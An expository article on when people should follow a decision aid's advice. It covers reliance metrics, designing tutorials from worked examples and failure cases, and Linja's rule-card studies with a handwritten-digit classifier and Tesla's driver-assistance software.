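*When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (Lehner, Mullin and Cohen, 2013) gives a short probability analysis of when an aid's advice is worth considering at all. The analysis dates from the late 1980s; 2013 is the year of the online copy. It allows for problems with many possible answers, where a user who rejects the advice still has to find the solution.

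In one example, the aid is right 70% of the time and the user working alone is right 60% of the time. The user considers each recommendation and accepts half of them at random. Considering advice takes time, so when the user rejects it and solves the problem unaided, accuracy drops to 40%. The combined accuracy is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 55%, which is worse than either the aid or the user alone.

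To bring in discrimination, let *h* be the share of right advice that the user accepts, *f* the share of wrong advice that the user accepts, and *u* the user's accuracy after rejecting advice. Then

accuracy = *ph* + *u*[*p*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

If the user accepts 70% of right advice and 30% of wrong advice, accuracy rises to 66%. This is better than working alone, but it's still worse than accepting everything, which would give 70%. Rearranging the formula shows why. The user beats the policy of accepting everything only if

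*u*(1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) > *p*(1 − *h*)(1 − *u*)

The left side is the share of cases in which the user rejects wrong advice and then finds the right answer, and the right side is the share in which the user rejects right advice and then gets the problem wrong. Here the user corrects wrong advice in 8.4% of cases and replaces right advice with a wrong answer in 12.6%.

In this example, if the user had enough time to still solve 60% of problems after rejecting the advice, the same discrimination would give 74% accuracy, which is higher than either the user or the aid achieves alone. A tutorial could therefore teach users to tell good advice from bad and still fail to improve on automatic acceptance, because users have no time on the job to work out a better answer.

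Users who are very good at telling right advice from wrong can benefit even from a mediocre aid. With an aid that is right only 55% of the time, a user who accepts 90% of its right advice and 10% of its wrong advice solves 68% of problems, despite the time lost. Lehner and colleagues also consider users who know little about the aid but can predict with 70% accuracy whether they would solve a problem themselves. If these users consult an aid that is right 70% of the time only when they expect to fail, and the prediction takes no time, they solve 74%. So teaching people about their own weak spots may be as valuable as teaching them about the aid's.

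### What the user would have answered alone

Counting how often the final decision matches the advice can also make users appear to rely on the right advice when they ignore the aid. Suppose a user answers yes-or-no questions with 70% accuracy and never looks at the aid. If the user's errors are unrelated to the aid's, the user will agree with 70% of its right advice and 30% of its wrong advice, and the formula will give a sensitivity of about 1.0.

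Schemmer and colleagues deal with this by asking for an answer before showing the advice. The user can then keep the first answer or change it. They count only the cases in which the first answer and the advice disagree and one of them is right, and calculate two ratios:

- *Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases in which the user switched to the aid's right answer, out of all cases in which the user was wrong at first and the aid was right.
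- *Relative self-reliance* is the share of cases in which the user kept a right answer, out of all cases in which the user was right at first and the aid was wrong.

A user who relied on advice perfectly would score 100% on both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Each ratio is easy to misread by itself, because a user who tends to reject advice will score well on self-reliance and one who tends to accept it will score well on AI reliance. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance and lowered relative self-reliance.

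A single ratio can mislead, as an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues shows. About 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Without explanations, relative self-reliance was 72% and relative AI reliance was 30%. The paper takes the 72% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But they switched to the aid's answer in 28% of cases when it was wrong and 30% when it was right, so they barely distinguished between the two (a sensitivity of about 0.04). They mostly kept their first answer regardless of the advice. With explanations, the switching rates were 31% and 39%, and sensitivity was about 0.2.

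The ratios also leave out every case in which the user and the aid start with the same wrong answer. A good lesson might help users correct these errors by prompting them to look again at a kind of case that the aid handles badly, but the ratios would not reflect that improvement. Final accuracy includes these cases, which is one reason to report it alongside the ratios.

Studies now routinely ask users for their own answer before showing them the advice, as 20 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review did. Schoeffer and colleagues object that many real decisions include no such step, and that people may stick to an answer once they have given it. A study of a tool that shows its advice immediately could instead collect unaided answers from a separate group, or from the same people on a different day.

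### Measuring reliance by what it costs

The ratios give equal weight to every mistake about whether to follow the aid. But if the aid and the user are equally likely to be right on a case, it hardly matters which one the user follows. And advice that proves wrong may still have been sensible to follow. For these reasons, *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measures reliance by how much of the possible reward the user loses.

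They define the reliance level as the probability that the user chooses the aid's answer when it differs from the user's own. They then compare the user's actual score, *B*, with three others:

- The baseline, *R*₀, is the better of two fixed policies: always following the aid, or never following it.
- The benchmark, *R*, is the expected score of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and chooses the better answer on each case.
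- *R*ᵐ is the best score that an ideal decision-maker could get with the same reliance level as the actual user.

The difference *R* − *R*₀ is the most that anyone could gain by choosing case by case. Guo and colleagues express two kinds of loss as fractions of it:

reliance loss = (*R* − *R*ᵐ) / (*R* − *R*₀)

discrimination loss = (*R*ᵐ − *B*) / (*R* − *R*₀)

Reliance loss comes from following the aid too much or too little. Discrimination loss comes from following it on the wrong cases.

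The earlier example of 700 common and 300 rare cases shows the difference. Always following the aid gave 800 correct decisions, and following it only on common cases gave 875, which is 75 more. If there are two possible answers and the user's errors are unrelated to the aid's, the user and the aid disagree on 380 cases. Of these, 224 are common, so the ideal user follows the aid in 59% of disagreements. Someone who always follows it has a reliance loss of 1 and no discrimination loss. Someone who follows it in a random 59% of disagreements has the right reliance level but makes only about 759 correct decisions. Their reliance loss is 0, but their discrimination loss is about 1.5. This second person's problem is that they don't know which cases are common and which are rare, and telling them to trust the aid more or less wouldn't fix that.

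Guo and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. They reanalysed a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law school admission questions with an AI's help. The participants had followed the AI too often, and Bansal's team suspected that this was why explanations had not helped. But the reliance loss was very small, while the discrimination loss was large. This is a good argument for teaching users about particular kinds of case rather than giving them general advice to be careful.

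The reanalysis also included a study in which participants predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Some answered before seeing the AI's prediction, and others saw it immediately. Answering first reduced the reliance loss but slightly increased the discrimination loss, so the measuring procedure can affect the results.

The main difficulty with the method is estimating the benchmark. When every case is a unique text, the data contain only one outcome for each, so the benchmark can be calculated with hindsight, using the known outcome as the right answer. This makes the benchmark too high and counts some unforeseeable errors as failures of discrimination. Guo and colleagues' conclusions held when they used a more cautious estimate that groups similar cases together. For a tutorial, the most useful benchmark may be the score someone could get by applying the taught rule perfectly.

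### What a fair test of training requires

A test must include enough cases on which the aid is wrong. Suppose the aid is right on 80% of cases and the user on 70%, and their errors are unrelated. In a test of 20 cases, the user will start with a right answer and then get wrong advice only about three times on average. One changed decision then moves the user's relative self-reliance by about 33 percentage points. A user who never follows wrong advice has a rate of 0%, for which z is infinite, so researchers have to pool users or apply a small correction. Recruiting more people makes the averages steadier, but if everyone sees the same few errors, the result may depend on peculiarities of those cases.

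Studies can include more errors than the aid would normally make. Schemmer and colleagues' aid was 86% accurate, but each participant saw eight right and eight wrong recommendations. In *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), an experiment on logical reasoning, the aid was right on four of every six problems. Extra errors give better estimates of how people respond to wrong advice, but they distort overall accuracy. If half the advice in the earlier example were wrong, users would get 50% of decisions right before training, 50% after Course A and 75% after Course B. Course A would look harmless, although at the real error rate users make 18 fewer correct decisions per 100 after taking it. Course B would appear to raise accuracy by 25 points, when the real gain is 10.

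Researchers can correct for this by measuring the two rates in the test and calculating the accuracy they would produce at the real error rate. However, people who notice many errors may become more sceptical during the test, and then the measured rates will not apply to everyday use. Withholding feedback, as Schemmer and colleagues did in their main task, should reduce this effect. Adding a second test with a realistic share of errors is safer.

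The trials of the Leeds system suggested that practice with feedback can improve decisions by itself, so a study needs a control group that gets the same practice without the lesson about the aid. The tutorial in *Knowing About Knowing* gave participants four problems, with feedback on their performance and explanations of the correct answers. A lesson like this might improve people's reasoning, their judgement of their own ability, or their use of the advice. Comparing the groups' first, unaided answers helps to separate better reasoning from better reliance. A group that gets only a one-sentence warning about where the aid fails would also be useful. If that group does as well as the one that gets the tutorial, there's little reason to build a tutorial.

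Finally, the test cases must be new to the user, who might otherwise remember that the aid was wrong about a particular photograph. They must also include exceptions to the lesson. Suppose a tutorial teaches that an aid is unreliable on photographs taken at night. If the aid is wrong on every night photograph in the test, users who reject all advice at night will get a perfect score. The test should therefore include night photographs that the aid gets right and daytime ones that it gets wrong, in roughly their real proportions. Real aids make this easier because their errors are as irregular as those users will meet later. Seven of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used simulated aids, whose designers can make the errors follow a rule as closely as they choose.

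## How a lesson is built from worked examples and failure cases

To build a lesson about a decision aid, a designer collects the aid's errors, finds what they have in common and chooses a few cases to show. Learners then predict what will happen in further cases, get feedback with reasons, and take a test.

Most of the research behind these steps comes from teaching algebra, physics and programming, where students learn to solve problems themselves. Users of a decision aid have to judge an answer the aid has already given, so the findings may not all apply to them.

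In an invented example, a decision aid estimates the probability that a rumoured company takeover will happen, and the editor of a business news site publishes the story if that probability is above 70%. Only 10% of the rumours that reach the newsroom turn out to be true. A report of the deal in another publication is six times as likely if the rumour is true as if it is false, so each report has a likelihood ratio of 6.

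The aid treats all reports as independent. One report raises the odds from 1/9 to 6/9, a probability of 40%. A second raises them to 36/9, a probability of 80%. The 80% is right if two journalists found the story separately. If the second publication only repeated the first, it added no evidence, and the right answer is still 40%. An editor who believed the 80% would publish a story that is more likely to be false than true.

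### Finding errors worth teaching

Whoever writes this lesson could spot the double counting in the formula, but would still need past cases to find out how often publications copy each other. If an aid learned from data, the lesson writer has to start with a collection of past cases, which should include the aid's successes as well as its errors.

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, propose two measures for deciding which patterns to teach:

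coverage = errors in the group / all the aid's errors

error ratio = errors in the group / correct answers in the group

In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, the aid made 165 of its 200 errors on rare cases and got 135 rare cases right. The rare cases therefore have a coverage of 82.5% and an error ratio of 1.22, compared with 17.5% and 0.05 for the common cases, so the lesson should be about the rare ones. A pattern needs to do reasonably well on both measures. "Difficult questions" might cover nearly all of an aid's errors but also many of its successes, while a description that fits three odd cases could have a high error ratio but hardly any coverage.

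Stringham and colleagues sorted school mathematics problems into groups by the skill required. They counted a group as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, which means that the aid is wrong in at least a third of attempts. For the language model GPT-3.5 Turbo, five skills passed this threshold and together covered 37.6% of its errors. For the stronger GPT-4o, only one skill passed, and it covered 11.2% of errors. A lesson about that skill would not warn users about the other 89%. If this is typical, lesson authors will have fewer skills worth teaching as aids improve.

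The threshold should also depend on how well users do alone, because an aid with an error ratio of 0.5 is still right two thirds of the time. Stringham and colleagues acknowledge having no solution for users who know they shouldn't rely on the AI but can't do the task themselves.

Next, the author has to describe the pattern using a cue that users can see before they decide. "Copied reports" is a usable description only if the editor can find out where each publication got the story. Even an accurate description may not be enough. In Stringham and colleagues' user study, 20 people (doctoral students in language processing and their friends) said whether they would use an AI model for each of 20 multiple-choice questions. They then learned descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses and judged the same questions again.

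Eighteen of the 20 participants became better at anticipating when the model would fail. There was no control group, so some of this improvement may have come from seeing the questions a second time. The results varied widely by subject. Accuracy rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts, but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning. Participants seem to have matched some questions to descriptions that didn't clearly apply. Showing examples of what a description does and doesn't cover might prevent some of these mistakes.

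### Choosing the cases

The classic evidence for worked examples comes from algebra. In 1985, Sweller and Cooper found that students needed considerably less time to study worked examples than to solve conventional problems, and then solved similar problems faster and with fewer mistakes. The benefit was limited to problems with the same structure as the examples.

In *Learning from Examples*, Atkinson, Derry and colleagues (2000) review the research that followed. Students given only practice problems tended to use trial and error, while those who first saw worked examples appeared to pay more attention to a problem's structure. They also note that superficial features often mislead beginners, and they recommend several examples of each type of problem, with matching practice problems close by.

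In the newsroom, the wording of a report is a superficial feature. Two journalists can write almost the same headline about a deal that each discovered alone, and a website can completely rewrite a story that it took from somewhere else. The lesson should therefore vary the wording and the source separately:

| Headlines | Where the second publication got the story | The aid shows | Right answer |
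|---|---|---|---|
| Different | Its own contact at the buyer's bank | 80% | 80% |
| Nearly identical | Its own contact at the seller's law firm | 80% | 80% |
| Nearly identical | The first publication | 80% | 40% |
| Different | The first publication | 80% | 40% |

A learner who judges by the headlines will get half of these cases wrong, because the cue that separates the successes from the failures is the source.

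The lesson should begin with a success, because learners need to see the aid work before they can learn much from a failure. The first failure should then differ from that success in only one fact, the source of the second report. In their 2021 paper on principles of explanation, Mueller and colleagues compare this kind of contrast to a scientific experiment. If only one thing changes and the result changes too, that thing must be the cause. They also warn that randomly chosen examples may not help at all. In the newsroom pair, the right answer falls from 80% to 40% while the aid's answer stays the same, which shows the learner that the aid doesn't account for where reports come from.

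In a harder, boundary case, both journalists cite "a person close to the deal", who may or may not be the same person. If past cases show that a second report of this kind is only twice as likely when the rumour is true as when it is false, the odds are 1/9 × 6 × 2 = 12/9, and the right answer is 57%. The second report raises the probability, but not enough to justify publishing. Without such a case, learners might conclude that every report is either fully independent or worthless.

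Software testers use a similar method to find the edges of a program's behaviour. Akbarova, Dobslaw and Feldt (2026), in *Understanding on the Edge*, give the example of a program that accepts one email address and rejects another that differs by a single dot. They asked 27 software professionals to rate a language model's explanations of 20 such pairs, and 63.5% of the ratings were positive. But one explanation contained an invented claim, and its median rating for correctness was still neutral. An author who uses a language model to write the reasons in a lesson should therefore check them, because learners may not notice errors.

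Research on other kinds of learning also supports placing cases side by side. Linja cites an experiment by Gick and Holyoak (1983) in which people who compared two analogous stories were more likely to apply what they had learned to new situations. Kornell and Bjork (2008) taught people to recognise painters' styles and found that they did better on new paintings if they had studied the artists in mixed order rather than one at a time, though most participants believed the opposite. An editor sorting new rumours into two kinds has a fairly similar task, so it makes sense to mix successes and failures after the first pair.

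The layout of an example can matter as much as its content. Atkinson and colleagues describe geometry experiments by Tarmizi and Sweller (1988) in which worked examples lost their advantage when students had to combine a diagram with a separate text. Writing the explanations into the diagram restored the advantage. A lesson for the newsroom should probably put the explanation next to the source line in the picture of the screen.

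### Prediction, explanation and feedback

Once learners have seen a few solved cases, they should predict the outcome of the next one before they see it. In the newsroom lesson, they need to predict both the number the aid will show and whether it will be right. For a copied report, a good answer is "80%, which is too high". Predicting the outcome prevents learners from passively accepting an explanation they couldn't have produced.

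Users should then say why. This advice goes back to Chi, Bassok and colleagues, who recorded college students thinking aloud as they studied worked examples in mechanics. In *Self-explanations* (1989), they reported that good students gave many explanations for the steps, including the conditions under which each applied. A follow-up, *The Content of Self-Explanations*, concluded that these explanations helped complete the students' understanding of the underlying principles.

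Good students might explain more to themselves because they already understand more. Bielaczyc, Pirolli and Brown (1995) tested this by training some of 24 programming beginners in the strategies that successful students had used. The trained students improved more than the others, both in using the strategies and in solving problems. The training also covered ways for students to monitor their own understanding, so the improvement may not have come from self-explanation alone. The closest evidence from users of a decision aid is Berry and Broadbent's river pollution experiment, which did not test whether people recognised bad advice.

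Later evidence is less favourable to self-explanation. *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* (2023) found that worked examples helped on average, but helped less when lessons added prompts to self-explain. A tutorial should therefore probably use short questions about the cue, such as where the second publication got its story, rather than require a long explanation after every case.

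The same meta-analysis found smaller benefits when lessons included incorrect examples, but failure cases have a different purpose. An incorrect algebra solution shows students what not to do, and they can learn the right method without it. Users of a decision aid need to learn about its mistakes, so the lesson has to include them. *A framework for learning from erroneous examples and meta-analysis of empirical research* (2025), which combines 177 results from 42 papers, highlights the design of activities in which learners explain an error. How to design these activities is probably a more useful question for tutorials than whether to include errors.

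After each prediction, the learner gets feedback, which in Linja's method comes immediately and includes the reason as well as the verdict. The reason matters most when an aid gives probabilities, because a single outcome can mislead. Of 100 rumours with a copied second report, 40 will still turn out to be true, and the aid's 80% estimate will look right in those cases. Of 100 rumours with two independent reports, 20 will be false, and the aid will look wrong in those cases even though its estimate was correct.

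Suppose a lesson shows one rumour of each kind and reveals only whether each came true. The chance that the independent rumour comes true and the copied one doesn't is 0.8 × 0.6 = 48%, so fewer than half of the learners would see the pattern the author wants to teach. Another 8% would see the reverse. The feedback should therefore give the right probability and explain how to get it: "The aid's estimate is too high. The second site took its story from the first, so there is only one piece of evidence, and the answer is 40%."

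Some workplace evidence suggests that practice on realistic cases works. The 2019 review by Mueller and colleagues describes Sherlock, a computer tutor that taught Air Force technicians to find faults in electronic equipment. After the training, apprentices with three years' experience outperformed technicians with ten or more. About 25 hours with Sherlock were equivalent to four years of learning on the job. However, the technicians were learning to diagnose equipment, not to judge a machine's advice.

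### Testing learners and withdrawing the examples

Since the algebra students improved only on problems with the same structure as their examples, a test should check whether learners can also solve problems with a different structure. One item for the newsroom might start with a probability of 20% and add three reports, each with a likelihood ratio of 4. The aid multiplies the starting odds of 1/4 by 64 and shows 94%. But the third report cites the second, so only two reports are independent and the right answer is 80%.

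Another item could reverse the direction of the aid's error. The rumour starts at 50%, and two publications deny it, the second by quoting the first. If a denial is six times as likely when the rumour is false, the aid will count the denial twice and show 3%, when the right answer is 14%. A learner who has memorised "copied reports make the number too high" will get this wrong, while one who has understood the double counting will see that the aid's number is too low. The test also needs rumours with nearly identical headlines but separate sources, to catch learners who have become suspicious of everything.

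At work, editors can skip this arithmetic by deleting the copied report from the aid and reading off the new number. The lesson should teach this workaround, because recognising a bad estimate helps editors little if they have no way to replace it.

Tests can also record how sure learners are of their answers. Linja suggests a five-point scale that runs from "definitely" one output to "definitely" the other, with "unsure" in the middle. An editor who is certain that the aid is right about a copied report needs more help than one who is unsure.

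Worked examples become less useful as people learn and can eventually hold them back, which researchers call the expertise reversal effect. Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All* describes a meta-analysis by Tetzlaff and colleagues of 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants, in which students with little prior knowledge learned more when they had more support. *Exploring the Design and Impact of Interactive Worked Examples* (2026) similarly reports that, in research on computer tutors, stronger learners can benefit from less guidance and more independent practice, and weaker ones from direct guidance. Atkinson and colleagues add that examples matter most when people are still solving problems by analogy, while practice becomes critical when the aim is fast, automatic performance.

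A tutorial can apply this by opening with two or three prediction questions. Learners who answer correctly go straight to further practice, and the others see the solved cases first. The tutorial's author shouldn't sort people by job experience, because someone can be an expert in the task and a beginner with the aid. An experienced editor may recognise a copied story in seconds without knowing that the aid counts it twice.

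In Stringham and colleagues' study, the average gain was 20 percentage points among people without graduate training in computer science and 11 points among those with it. This fits the idea that beginners benefit more from instruction, but the evidence is weak because the study had only 20 participants. Everyone got the same lesson, so the study can't show whether the experts would have done better with less guidance.

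### Formats of Cognitive Tutorials

Linja lists ten formats that a Cognitive Tutorial can take. Several of them would suit the newsroom.

A *walkthrough* follows one case through the aid step by step. The learner sees the probability start at 10%, rise to 40% after the first report and reach 80% after the second. This is a good way to introduce the aid, but the learner can follow every step without deciding anything.

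In *forced-choice scenarios*, the learner has to make a decision, such as which of two rumours to publish. If the aid gives both rumours 80%, the learner can only choose between them by judging their sources.

With *induced errors*, the learner makes the aid fail. For example, an editor could enter the same report three times and see the estimate rise from 40% to 80% to 96%. This takes under a minute and is hard to forget, but it requires a working copy of the aid and an error that learners can produce at will. The outputs must also be real. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021), which tested onboarding with a simulated AI, warns that fabricated predictions in a lesson could be used to manipulate workers into relying on an AI when the stakes are high.

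A *counterfactual contrast* changes one fact to show what would happen. Linja also lists sequences that include semifactuals, changes that leave the outcome the same. In the newsroom, changing the headline leaves the right answer at 80%, while changing the second report's source lowers it to 40%. The two changes show learners that they should check the source and can ignore the headline.

Learners can also attempt a new problem and then compare their answer with an *expert's solution*. *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021) describes such a tutorial for people who label passages of text with the help of automatic suggestions. Users label a passage, then see their labels beside the expert's, with a score and a description of each difference. The tutorial is meant to teach both the task and roughly how accurate the automatic features are. Users can learn about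 accuracy this way only if they notice which of their mistakes came from the suggestions, so it would help to mark those mistakes.

The *mental model matrix* is more useful to the author than to the learner. ShadowBox divides it into four boxes: how the system works, how it fails, how to make it work and how the user gets confused. For the news aid, the entries could be "it multiplies evidence", "it counts copied reports twice", "users should delete copies" and "80% looks like independent confirmation". An author who can't fill in the last box probably needs to watch some users before writing the lesson.

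The list also includes cheat sheets and training in rules, which Linja developed into the rule cards of Explicit Rule Learning. The list doesn't rank the formats, so lesson writers have to choose mainly by what they have available. A walkthrough requires an aid whose steps people can follow, which rules out most neural networks. Forced choices and contrasts need only saved cases with known answers, so they work for almost any aid.

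### Cases or an account of how the aid works

Another way to prepare users is to explain how the aid works internally. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012), in *Tell Me More?*, tested this with 62 people and a music recommender that worked like an internet radio station. Users named an artist to start a station, then steered it by rating songs or adding guidelines, such as a preference for garage rock.

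All participants took a 15-minute lesson on how to operate the station. About half got another 15 minutes on how it chose songs. They learned, for example, how the software measured the similarity of artists, where it found the words that describe their music, and which features it extracted from the audio files. Everyone then used the station at home over five days.

The researchers measured understanding with six questions about how best to steer the station in given situations. People who had learned how the recommender worked scored significantly higher both right after the lesson and five days later. Neither group's average changed significantly in between, so using the station did not make up for the missing lesson. However, the group without the explanation became more confident, and its average rating of its own understanding rose from 4.5 to 5.25 out of 7, about the same as the other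 group's 5.3.

This is a good reason to teach users before they start. Users never saw why the station had chosen a song, so they could keep a wrong idea for days while growing more sure of it. A tutorial with predictions and feedback would expose such an idea much sooner.

The longer lesson had weaker effects on what people got out of the station. The two groups did not differ significantly in how satisfied they were with its playlists. People whose understanding improved most over the five days found the effort of adjusting the station more worthwhile, but this explained only 7% of the variation in their answers, and the correlation may partly reflect how interested they were in the station. However, 22 of the 30 people who had the longer lesson became more confident about using computers in general, compared with 16 of the 32 others. The longer-lesson group also reported no greater mental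 effort than the others, so the technical details don't seem to have overwhelmed them.

The experiment by Kulesza and colleagues shows that 15 minutes of explanation can give ordinary users a better and lasting understanding of how a system works. It doesn't show whether a lesson built from cases would have done better or worse, because no group learned from cases. It also couldn't test selective reliance, because musical taste has no right answers.

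In the newsroom example, an editor who learns that the aid multiplies the evidence from each report could work out that copies count twice, and that the estimate will be wrong if rumours have become more reliable than they used to be. This one explanation covers both failures, even if the lesson's author forgot one of them, but the editor has to draw these conclusions alone, probably in a hurry. The case-based lesson, by contrast, makes copied reports easy to recognise but doesn't protect against an outdated prior.

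An experiment could compare teaching the formula with teaching cases by giving two groups of editors equally long lessons, one on each, and testing both groups on copied reports and outdated priors. The editors who studied cases should do better on the copied reports, and those who studied the formula might do better on the outdated priors. There is little reason to choose between the two for an aid this simple, because the feedback on each case can easily include a sentence about multiplication. An explanation of how a neural network works rarely lets users predict its failures, so a lesson on one has to rely much more on cases.

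## Teaching a rule together with its examples

A lesson made only of cases leaves learners to find the pattern themselves, so Explicit Rule Learning adds a stated rule to the examples and practice. Linja tested the method on software that reads handwritten digits and on Tesla's driver-assistance software.

### What examples leave learners to guess

The digit software is a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories (here the digits 0 to 9). It sometimes reads a 0 as a 6. To learn when this happens, someone could compare zeros it read correctly with zeros it read as sixes. But two handwritten zeros differ in many ways, such as slant, width and whether the circle is closed, and the examples don't show which difference leads to the error.

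Suppose a learner considers ten yes-or-no features, and only one of them determines the classifier's answer. If each of the other nine is present in half of all digits, each has a 1 in 32 chance of matching the answer in all of the first five examples. The chance that at least one of the nine does so is about 25%.

More examples would soon expose these coincidences if the real pattern had no exceptions, but it usually has some. In Linja's sample, the classifier read 78% of unclosed zeros as sixes. If learners each see five such zeros, only 29% will see all five misread. The other 71% will see at least one exception and may discard the right idea.

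Linja gives further reasons to doubt that examples alone are enough. A few examples may not reveal a pattern, and many can overload the learner's memory. People may also assume that the software reads digits the way they do. When learners who have studied only examples give a wrong answer, a teacher can't easily tell which mistaken idea led to it.

Stating the rule avoids this guesswork, but some patterns are hard to put into words. In *When instructions don't help*, Rosedahl, Serota and Ashby (2021) taught 58 people to sort items into categories. Telling them the best strategy in advance helped when a simple rule separated the categories, but not when membership depended on overall similarity. "The circle is not closed" is a simple rule, but if a classifier misreads zeros with a certain mix of slant, width and thickness, a written description may not help much, and learners may still need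 many examples.

### The rule card and the practice

A rule card is one page that explains a rule, shows cases where it holds and cases where it doesn't, gives its frequency, and ends with a short summary. The card for zeros explains that the classifier often misclassifies an unclosed 0 as a 6. This may be because an incomplete circle looks more like the sixes in the classifier's training data than like the zeros.

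To measure how often this rule holds, Linja collected 100 unclosed zeros and 100 closed ones. The classifier read 78 of the unclosed zeros as sixes and 60 of the closed ones as zeros. Someone who applied the rule to all 200 would correctly predict the classifier's reading of 138, or 69%. Linja checked about 20 such patterns across four digits and kept the two most frequent for each digit, for eight rules in total.

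These frequencies probably don't apply to everyday use. The classifier was right on 89.2% of ordinary test digits, but the studies used a hand-picked set in which it was wrong half the time, as the students knew. If the 78% comes from a similar set, Bayes' rule can convert it to a figure for everyday use. Among unclosed zeros in the set, the odds of a misreading are 78 to 22, or about 3.55. Before considering the shape, the odds of an error are 1 in the set but 10.8 to 89.2, or about 0.121, in everyday use. Multiplying 3.55 by 0.121 gives odds of 0.43, so the classifier would misread about 30% of unclosed zeros in everyday use.

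If zeros are as error-prone as other digits, a user who sees an unclosed 0 in everyday use should still expect the classifier to read it correctly. The rule remains useful because, on the same assumption, the risk for a closed zero is only 7%. But a card that gave the misreading rate as 78% would make users far too suspicious. Card authors should give the frequency for the cases users will actually meet.

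After studying the card, the learner predicts how the classifier will read new digits. Even when the learner's prediction is right, the feedback explains how the rule applies, so learners who never see the card can still learn the rule.

Linja recommends that a rule name the relevant features, the likely output, the context and the conditions under which the output would change. People choosing among many possible rules should favour those about frequent or dangerous errors. The dissertation also suggests rules for other systems, but Linja did not test these rules. One is that payment-fraud software may flag a card used in two countries within two hours, even though both purchases were in Sault Ste. Marie, the name of neighbouring cities in Michigan and Ontario. Users could recognise that situation. Another is that a medical system may make errors on patients unlike those in its training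 data, but doctors could not recognise such patients from the rule alone.

### Four studies with handwritten digits

Linja ran four online studies with psychology students who had never used the classifier. Each student completed four sections, each with different digits, a different kind of training and a 32-item test. Students had to predict how the classifier would read a digit. Since it misread half of the digits, guessing would get about 50% correct.

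Study 1 compared different kinds of examples without teaching any rules. The 58 students saw 40 examples before each test. They were right 51% of the time after seeing only digits that the classifier had read correctly, and 56% after seeing only its errors. When they saw both kinds, they scored 56% if the two were mixed and 55% if they came in separate blocks. Seeing errors helped a little, but the order of the examples made no significant difference, unlike in the experiment with painters' styles.

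The next three studies compared examples and parts of Explicit Rule Learning with no training:

| Training | Study 2 (51 students) | Study 3 (45 students) | Study 4 (46 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 73% | 74% |
| Examples only | 69% | 81% | not tested |
| Rule card only | not tested | not tested | 85% |
| Practice with feedback only | 73% | 87% | 88% |
| Rule card and practice | 73% | 92% | 91% |

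Linja also changed the test after Study 1, so the method can't be credited with the whole rise from about 55% in Study 1 to over 90% in Studies 3 and 4. In Study 1, students had to predict both zeros read as sixes and sixes read as zeros, and Linja had chosen the digits without looking for patterns. Study 2 kept only one direction for each pair (zeros read as sixes, for example) and used digits that showed the patterns more clearly. The new instructions also stressed that students should predict the classifier's answer, not give their own reading.

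The scoring also changed. Study 1 counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer, so a student who chose it on 10% of items and guessed on the rest would score only 45%. Study 2 removed this option. With all these changes, students scored 65% without any training, nine points above the best result in Study 1.

Study 3 removed digits that appeared in both the training and the test, as well as digits that fit more than one rule. The score without training rose to 73%. The full method's advantage over no training grew from 8 points to 19, although the method was largely the same. A test in which every digit fits exactly one rule suits people who have just learned the rules.

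The high scores also suggest that the test contained fewer exceptions than the classifier's record did. Applying the unclosed-zero rule perfectly gave only 69% on Linja's sample of 200. The second rule for each digit may have helped, but probably not enough to raise students' scores to 92%.

Comparisons within a study are more reliable because all the students took the same test. In Study 3, examples alone raised accuracy by 8 points over no training, so they did help once they contained a clear pattern. The full method raised accuracy by another 11 points. Both gains were statistically significant. The examples were the same pictures that appeared on the rule cards, so the choice of pictures doesn't explain the additional 11 points.

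Students scored well above chance without training, presumably because an unclosed 0 looks a bit like a 6 to people too. They may also have learned from the trained sections to look for gaps and loops, and applied this to the digits they had no training on. If so, the studies somewhat understate the effect of training.

### How much the rule adds to the examples

The full method's 11-point advantage over the examples condition could come from the rule, the practice with feedback, or both, since students in the examples condition received neither. The practice-only condition doesn't separate the two effects, because its feedback also contained the rule.

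Study 4 came closer by testing the card without practice. Compared with no training, the card alone raised accuracy by 11 points, practice alone by 14, and the two together by 17. Practice alone did not differ significantly from the card alone or from the combination, so a lesson with good feedback may not need a separate card. Linja points out that a card can still be useful afterwards as a reference while working with the system.

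Study 4 had no examples-only condition, so the nearest available comparison is with Study 3, which used the same kinds of digits and had almost identical untrained scores. The gain was 8 points from examples alone in Study 3 and 11 points in Study 4, where the rule card added a stated rule to the same sort of examples. With fewer than 50 students in each study, the 3-point difference could easily be chance.

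Practice might therefore account for more of the method's advantage than stating the rule does. An experiment could test this by giving one group practice with only "right" or "wrong" as feedback, and another group the same practice with the rule added. The rule would probably matter most for noisy patterns, like the one that few players in Bansal and colleagues' game found by trial and error.

### Four rules about a self-driving car

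Linja's fifth study used Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, which steers, brakes and chooses a path while a driver supervises. Unlike the decision aids discussed so far, it acts unless someone stops it, so the driver has to anticipate a mistake in time to take over.

The rules came from drivers' posts in the first six weeks after Tesla released a test version more widely in October 2021. Linja and colleagues had divided these posts into 273 statements, each about one event, and sorted them by theme. The most common problem was unexpected use of lanes, which two coders independently identified in 71 statements. Linja wrote two rules about lanes and two about excessive caution at stop signs and turns. One of the lane rules says that the car tends to drive in the middle of residential roads without painted lines. It may do this because it treats the two kerbs as the edges of its lane.

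Going from a first look at the system to finished training materials took less than six weeks and didn't require access to a Tesla. But without a car and a representative set of roads, Linja could not measure how often each rule held, so the cards showed a green, yellow or red traffic light instead. The colours combined how likely an event was with how dangerous it was, so a driver who saw a yellow light couldn't tell whether it meant a common nuisance or a rarer but serious hazard. Showing likelihood and danger separately would be better, even as rough estimates.

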